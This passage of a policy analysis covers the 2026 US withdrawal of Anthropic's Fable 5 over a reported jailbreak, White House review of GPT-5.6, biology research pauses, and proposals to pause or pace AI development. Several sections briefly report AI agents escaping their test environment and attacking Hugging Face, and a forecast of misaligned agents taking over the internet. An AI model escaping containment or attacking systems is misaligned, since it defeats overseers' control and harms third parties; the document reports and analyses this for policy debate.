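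Anthropic checked the Amazon report by giving the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have, though Anthropic had an interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have published none.

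The restriction ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to all users the next day.

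Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. The company published a longer list, which included earlier government access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The government had thus obtained more information through an unrelated limit than CAISI could demand under its agreements. But the promises bind only one company, and Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the exact terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, without giving criteria for doing so or a procedure for notice or appeal.

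Officials could force the withdrawal only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. Users reached Fable 5 over the internet, so the company could cut them off within hours. A similar letter to a developer that had already published its weights would have had almost no effect.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the letters, as it did the chip export caps. The government could act so fast because the letters need no public consultation.

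The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might help military intelligence services in named countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

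A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But the rule applies only when the technology itself is released, and Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its controls. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

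The government's best answer involves distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If access lets a rival copy much of a model's ability, denying access resembles denying the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. The essay also notes that the Trump administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have created a control category for model weights. That category would not have covered remote access either.

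Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the legal question open. A later administration cannot be very confident in the power, because the next company to receive such a letter might persuade a court to block it during an emergency.

Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress also objected. They included Jay Obernolte, who had just proposed suspending state AI laws. The four sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other available models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide, and why Commerce had apparently skipped the consultation that the 2018 act requires before the department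 identifies an emerging technology.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the White House asked it to limit the launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on July 8 that OpenAI could release the model widely, after more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials.

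OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. When OpenAI received its own request two weeks later, it knew what had then happened to Anthropic. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, Conner calls the earlier order an implicit threat to every developer. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI, but the order would have had much the same effect as a threat on a company deciding whether to agree.

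The review covered who could use the model, but the more serious problem that summer was inside OpenAI. Sol, one of the models in the attack on Hugging Face, belonged to the GPT-5.6 series. The period that METR and Redwood Research later examined includes the whole limited release, so officials were approving customers while OpenAI's own agents were getting out of their test environment. If the government had also asked about internal testing, it might have heard of the danger before Hugging Face did, although OpenAI says it didn't yet know about the danger itself.

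The framework due on August 1 has not made the process clearer. The White House finalised it but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the text and the legal authority behind it, then sued. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but refused at the end of October to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

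Conner lists open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to the British institute, which needs the developers' permission to test their models.

### An improvised power and one with conditions

The administration's first argument for flexibility is speed. Lutnick went from a tip to a withdrawal within three days of the release. California would need a new law to do the same, and the European Commission's emergency procedure is new and untried. Officials also could not easily have written the right condition in advance. Most laws on frontier models use training compute as their threshold, which does not measure what triggered the June withdrawal, a way around a released model's safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model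 release* (2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos, and who denied that the government was taking a heavier hand in general. Publishing the exact test for such abilities might also help attackers, or let developers train their models to score just below the limit.

The companies argue that nobody can comply with a rule that officials have not stated. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything, because all safeguards have such weaknesses. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and has since proposed mandatory testing. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry now missed Biden-style regulation.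 Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed a lack of preparation and called the approvals "almost vibes-based".

The worked example, in which a wrongly blocked technology loses its whole benefit of 10, can be used to estimate the loss from an improvised suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, which is a tenth of a model's life if it stays in use for about six months, so a wrongful suspension of that length would lose about 1. Even if officials suspended every safe model for 18 days, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as the loss from a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of missing a dangerous one. Short suspensions seem to lose little benefit on these numbers, so the administration has a better case than many of its critics allow.

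However, Lutnick's letter set no end date for the suspension and no condition for restoring access, so Legion LegalTech and other customers could not know whether to wait or to rebuild their products around another model. The sum also leaves out political misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected such misuse because the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss without the evidence behind the order. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other.

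The European power shows what conditions set in advance would add, and what they might cost.

| | Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | European Commission's power |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for acting | None published | A serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation, or an urgent risk and an apparent breach |
| Speed | About 90 minutes to comply | Slow in the ordinary procedure; faster in an emergency, but untested |
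| Challenge | No appeal procedure; a lawsuit over a disputed legal basis | Review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Models in internal use | Covers use by foreign employees | Not covered, because they are not on the market |

The American order does better in the last row. Because it covered foreign employees, it restricted work inside the laboratory, which the European law cannot do by withdrawing a model. But this was a side effect of export law, and a company that employed only Americans on a project could have carried on with the same dangerous model.

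The conditions need not be numerical. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since eight other models reproduced the exploit. The companies the scale would bind should not decide its final form, but CAISI could adapt it. Officials would then have to explain why a given jailbreak justified a suspension.

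Some of the test could stay classified if someone outside the executive branch could check how officials apply it. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. If each restriction expired after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge, the government could still act quickly, as it did on June 12, and a mistake would do less harm. A statute would also give the power a firmer legal basis than the current export-based theory, so a later government could count on having it.

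## Research pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took one company's models out of use for 18 days, but no government has paused the training of new models across the industry. The best evidence about general pauses therefore comes from biology. Scientists deferred certain genetic experiments in 1974. The US government stopped funding some work on dangerous viruses in 2014 and a wider range of research on dangerous microbes in 2025.

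### Eleven scientists ask their colleagues to stop

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape and spread.

In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For work with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully before starting. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause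 might lead scientists to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to use the pause to have the hazards tested, find ways of containing the new molecules and write guidelines. They proposed an international meeting early the next year to review the results.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Compliance was probably high because only a handful of laboratories had the technique and the list of deferred experiments was short. NIH also paid for much of the American research, so breaking the moratorium could have hurt a scientist's chances of further funding. The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some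 of the first experiments and were giving up their own work. By contrast, most signers of the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training did not run the laboratories concerned.

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on February 24–27, 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The participants replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Scientists could do low-risk work at an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 NIH turned this scheme into guidelines for the research it funded.

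### Most of the learning came after the pause

Scientists learned little about the dangers of recombinant DNA experiments during the seven-month pause. Much of the evidence came from tests that the NIH guidelines allowed. In the late 1970s, the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had dropped most of the restrictions by the early 1980s.

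This was dependent learning, in Fisher and Hanemann's sense, because scientists had to do some of the feared work to find out whether it was safe. The pause still helped, since it gave them time to design the containment that made such tests acceptable. The pause also left later officials free to change course. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so NIH could loosen its guidelines without new legislation.

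The guidelines also moved some work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it needed the highest level of containment to work with the human insulin gene. The experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, was the first to make human insulin in bacteria. It used private money and synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not then cover.

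Participants and historians disagree about whether the episode was a success. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and thought the danger had been imaginary. The historians Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky criticised Asilomar because its organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which left a technical question about containment that scientists could settle among themselves. If Wright and Krimsky are right, the pause preserved choices mainly for the scientists, and the wider public had less say in what followed.

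The pause did leave a lasting information-gathering rule. Institutions with NIH money must register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately for exposures in high-containment laboratories, according to NIH (2026). The public can request the reports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the system from recombinant DNA to all biohazards. Under the draft, instead of filing yearly updates about its committee, an institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years. The registration duty would then become a form of approval, as happened in China, but only after half a century.

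### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research alters a biological agent to give it new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit. Supporters say this helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear an accident or theft, since nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

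In 2012 two groups reported making H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which became a year-long moratorium, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

That October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Testing natural strains could generally continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials also asked scientists with existing grants or other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

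Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, which also reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading flu researcher, promised to start no new projects and to ask NIH about those under way, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

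The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later let ten of them continue, leaving eight influenza projects and three MERS projects paused. So many exemptions suggest that the first list was too broad, but they corrected much of the error without ending the pause.

The government planned six months for its biosecurity advisory board and the National Academies to deliberate, then three months to write a policy, but the process took 38 months. The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months, and the government took another 19 months to adopt a framework and lift the pause, in December 2017.

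During the pause, NIH commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Under the framework that followed, a Department of Health and Human Services committee reviewed projects likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic before they were funded. The committee saw only a handful of projects in its first five years, partly because it depended on the funding agency to refer them. The pause therefore led to a power to refuse projects case by case, but the committee had little chance to use it.

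The pause also depended on what grantees told their funder. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used NIH money for coronavirus research with Chinese partners. Its progress report of May 2016 revealed that the partners had already combined parts of different SARS-like viruses, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research. The group says NIH staff then referred the next experiments to an internal committee, which let them proceed. Whether the pause should have covered this work is still disputed, but officials did not have to decide until 19 months into the pause, after some of the work was done.

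The pause also could not reach all researchers. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* noted that a Dutch team had conducted one of the best-known H5N1 studies. It is unclear how much work moved abroad because of the pause.

### A suspension without exceptions

The Biden administration wrote a stricter review policy in 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump ordered it replaced the day before, after institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blamed Biden for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

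The definition covered work on any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven possible outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest. NIH accepted no requests for exceptions and gave grantees 12 days to review their own projects and report any it had missed.

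NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Most of these used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, and some tried to weaken it. Twelve fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that agency reviewers considered safe.

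NIH's account largely confirms that officials overruled the staff. In a post that OncoDaily reproduced as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said staff had been asked to list every project that might meet the definition, and had wrongly removed those they judged harmless. Memoli ordered a temporary pause on the full list until the new policy could settle each case. That procedure is reasonable if the new policy arrives quickly, but the policy took more than 14 months instead of four.

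The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, turned the pause on dangerous work into a ban on federal funding. Research that only might produce a dangerous result needs approval from an independent review body, which aims to decide within 90 days. Scientists who find that their project may meet the definition of banned research must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

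Much of the policy is about gathering information. Institutions with federal funding must report risky work even when someone else funds it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. Purely computational design of new biological agents remains legal unless it involves a listed foreign entity, but the White House will convene a group to monitor it, including the use of AI in such design.

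NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the ban as protection for American lives. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the ban's broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's strategy chief, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infectious disease experts raise similar concerns about preparedness in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

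NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept every flagged project paused until the agency had issued its guidance and the review body was in place. CIDRAP expected the new policy to start in mid-November 2026. On that schedule, a project suspended in July 2025 would have waited 16 months before its review could begin.

### Why the later pauses overran

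| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Gain-of-function, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the work | Scientists, voluntarily | Government, by withholding new grants | Government, by suspending or ending grants |
| What it covered | Two types of experiment | Certain work on three kinds of virus | Seven outcomes, for any pathogen or toxin |
| Exceptions | No formal process | Ten of 21 projects | None accepted |
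| Planned end | A conference early in 1975 | A new policy within a year | A new policy within 120 days |
| Actual end | Conference after 7 months, NIH guidelines after 23 | After 38 months | Policy after 14 months, with projects still suspended |

The scientists who organised Asilomar wanted to return to their experiments, so they had a strong reason to hold the meeting on time. The gain-of-function pauses of 2014 and 2025 lasted until officials finished a policy, and officials lost little by being late. The burden of delay fell on researchers, who could not end the pause themselves. A fixed expiry date would shift some of that burden to officials, but the pause might then lapse before anyone had learned enough. Fixed expiry dates would also suit emergency orders against AI models.

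Flexibility also mattered. Scientists in 1974 chose a narrow target, and officials in 2014 could release projects that did not belong on the list. The 2025 suspension was neither narrow nor open to such exceptions, and it displaced a review system that might have separated the dangerous projects from the harmless ones. Of the three pauses, it preserved options least well, because it stopped research on a disease that kills more than a million people a year while officials waited for a procedure to judge that research.

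### What does not carry over to AI

In all three cases NIH already had much of the information it needed, because scientists must describe their planned experiments when they apply for public money. The grant process therefore worked as a reporting rule, and NIH could enforce a pause by withholding funds. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so a government has no comparable records and cannot stop a training run by refusing a grant. It could cancel its own contracts with a developer, but the developer would still have other customers.

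Even in biology, funding conditions do not cover all research. The 2026 policy only encourages equivalent oversight at private laboratories without federal funds. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American entities would require further legislation. A pause on AI training would have to begin with a statute that binds private companies.

Commercial value may be the largest difference. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Three years later, a private company was ahead of the university teams in the effort to produce insulin. Berg argued in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should work out regulation with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI,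 and any company that paused would lose customers to competitors that kept training.

Commercial pressure might also change how a pause ends. Tuberculosis researchers had little influence over officials in 2025, and the suspension of their work dragged on. AI companies have money and political allies, so a pause on their work could end before anyone had done the studies it was meant to allow time for.

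A biologist can alter a bacterium in an ordinary laboratory, and an inspector might never notice. With a register of chips, governments could probably detect a forbidden AI training run more easily than a forbidden virus experiment, but they would find it much harder to persuade AI developers to stop than biologists.

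## Proposals to pause, ban or slow AI development

In 1974, a group of biologists deferred their own experiments. By contrast, the first well-known call to pause AI training, in March 2023, came mostly from people outside the companies that would have had to stop, and those companies continued. By late 2026, several of the companies' leaders wanted a slowdown, two members of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on the most dangerous systems, and campaigners had asked a court to halt work on the most advanced models.

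### The 2023 letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter proposed a voluntary pause that outsiders could verify, with governments imposing a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

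No major developer paused after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The first binding American measure came in October, when President Biden required some developers to report on their models but did not restrict development. Even a willing company would have had trouble following the letter's call to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took and the institute did not explain how to compare one model's power with another's.

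Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra months well, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good objection to pausing for technical research. But governments could have used the time to build institutions, which did not require stronger models. Three years later, more than a thousand AI company employees wrote that the tools for slowing the field still did not exist.

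### A ban in Congress and a lawsuit in San Francisco

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules, require developers to get approval in advance, and make violations crimes.

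The ban would last until Congress repealed it, but the length of the pause would depend on how fast officials worked. The American pauses on virus research in 2014 and 2025 also lasted until officials finished a policy, and both ran much longer than planned. For the AI pause, the department would not yet exist on the day the pause began. New York's much smaller AI office hired its first full-time employee about six months after the governor signed its final law.

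The magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill's definitions cover systems people already use. Any ban that tries to act early is open to this criticism. A law against superintelligence alone may not apply until somebody has built it, but because AI systems improve unevenly, a law against the abilities that lead up to it may include some that existing models have, such as the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The criminal penalties make careful wording more important, since American courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

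Supporters can reply that Congress could later repeal a mistaken ban but could not undo the release of a dangerous superintelligence. Passing the ban would take a great deal of political support, because President Trump could veto the bill. *Reason* reported that Casar now treats a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which California may also cap, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders still demands the wider ban, and in early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

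Rather than wait for Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California's attorney general used the same kind of law against OpenAI, but he wants to change how the company tests its models.

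If the campaigners won, a judge would enforce the halt until a court lifted it. The judge would have to decide what counts as a frontier model and when development had become safe enough to resume, without a regulator's staff. The order would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. The suit may also make executives more careful about what they say in public. Casper and colleagues described lawyers who, for the same reason, advise companies against writing down design dangers. Such caution would leave less information for a government that relies on companies to disclose risks.

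### An option to buy time

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. Signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a Google vice president for AI safety, and Amodei. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

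The employees who signed the statement ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. The statement would restrict nothing, so it sets no end date and needs no enforcer. The employees want the government to prepare a limit now and decide later whether to use it. Winter and Bullock's if-then rules rest on the same idea, but the employees want tools that work across borders, which are much harder to create.

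The request is modest enough to attract people who disagree about what comes next. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thinks survival requires slowing it. Both signed in a personal capacity, so the statement is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of company policy.

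*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. The group's long-term plan has countries coordinating before any of them regulates seriously at home, but the group now suggests that starting with American rules may be better.

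### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei asked for stronger rules in three essays published between June and November 2026. In the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why Anthropic had until then mostly supported information-gathering rules. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this repeatedly in its own safety policies, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. Transparency laws would preserve options and supply evidence for a better-targeted law later. By June 2026 he thought such measures were "not enough".

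Amodei's clearest evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, whose hacking ability persuaded him that the dangers were no longer speculative. Very little of this evidence could have come from the transparency laws he had supported, because only California's was in force. It came from building the model, which Fisher and Hanemann would call dependent learning. This supports Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught people little, but it also means that the evidence of danger came only once a dangerous model existed.

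Anthropic's testing proposal, released with the June essay, is based on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, or it could authorise and inspect private testers. If a model posed unacceptable risks in one of those areas, the government could block its deployment, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

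This is a power to stop releases, with no planned end. It would probably have required a report about the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, once OpenAI knew of it, but it could hardly have stopped an internal test because it covers only deployment.

That attack was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on September 12. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, having democratic governments and industry limit the pace together, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. A company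 could take only the first step by itself. He wrote that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

The third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law that would go well beyond the June plan. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states get there first and that AI will bring great benefits. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises the law's five principles and notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

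| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports with some parts removed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | Agreed in October to an assessment by METR |
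| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access in each company | Has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment of more capable models without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models |

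Everything in the last column is voluntary, and Amodei calls these steps experiments that may change. They do place a burden on the company. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei said that no incident had caused the six-week delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work falls short by January, but the company itself will judge whether the work is sufficient.

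### How much a waiting period slows progress

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the period Amodei recommends for the law, and attributed the gap to commercial pressure. Amodei had already said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

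A simple calculation shows how much the length matters. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it because it does more of the research. Six generations would take 354 days, and the last would take less than six. If developers waited after each of the first five models, the total would change as follows:

| Wait after each model | Time for six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
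|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 424 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 654 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 804 days | 4 |

The 14-day wait rules out the extreme case of new generations arriving days apart, but adds only a fifth to the total. The 90-day wait more than doubles it. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

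The waiting period should also be long enough for someone to discover a problem. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so two weeks may often be too short. A waiting period ends by itself, so a model would be delayed by 60 or 90 days if officials did nothing. In the virus cases, projects stayed suspended for years because officials did not act.

Amodei's fifth principle has no such automatic end. CyberScoop reported that he considered two ways to slow the field: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking models that lack corresponding safeguards. He preferred the second because it rewards companies for developing safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. No accepted measure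 shows whether safety has kept up with capability, so the decision would depend heavily on who ran the centre.

### Who agreed and who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all responded favourably to the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, and it had already fought the export caps. Parekh adds that Washington called the warning a hoax.

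Some researchers outside the companies also doubted the danger. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more code proved only that it was useful. Later evidence goes against them, at least on speed, as The Straits Times reported that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is still far from models building their successors without people, which Amodei accepts they cannot yet do.

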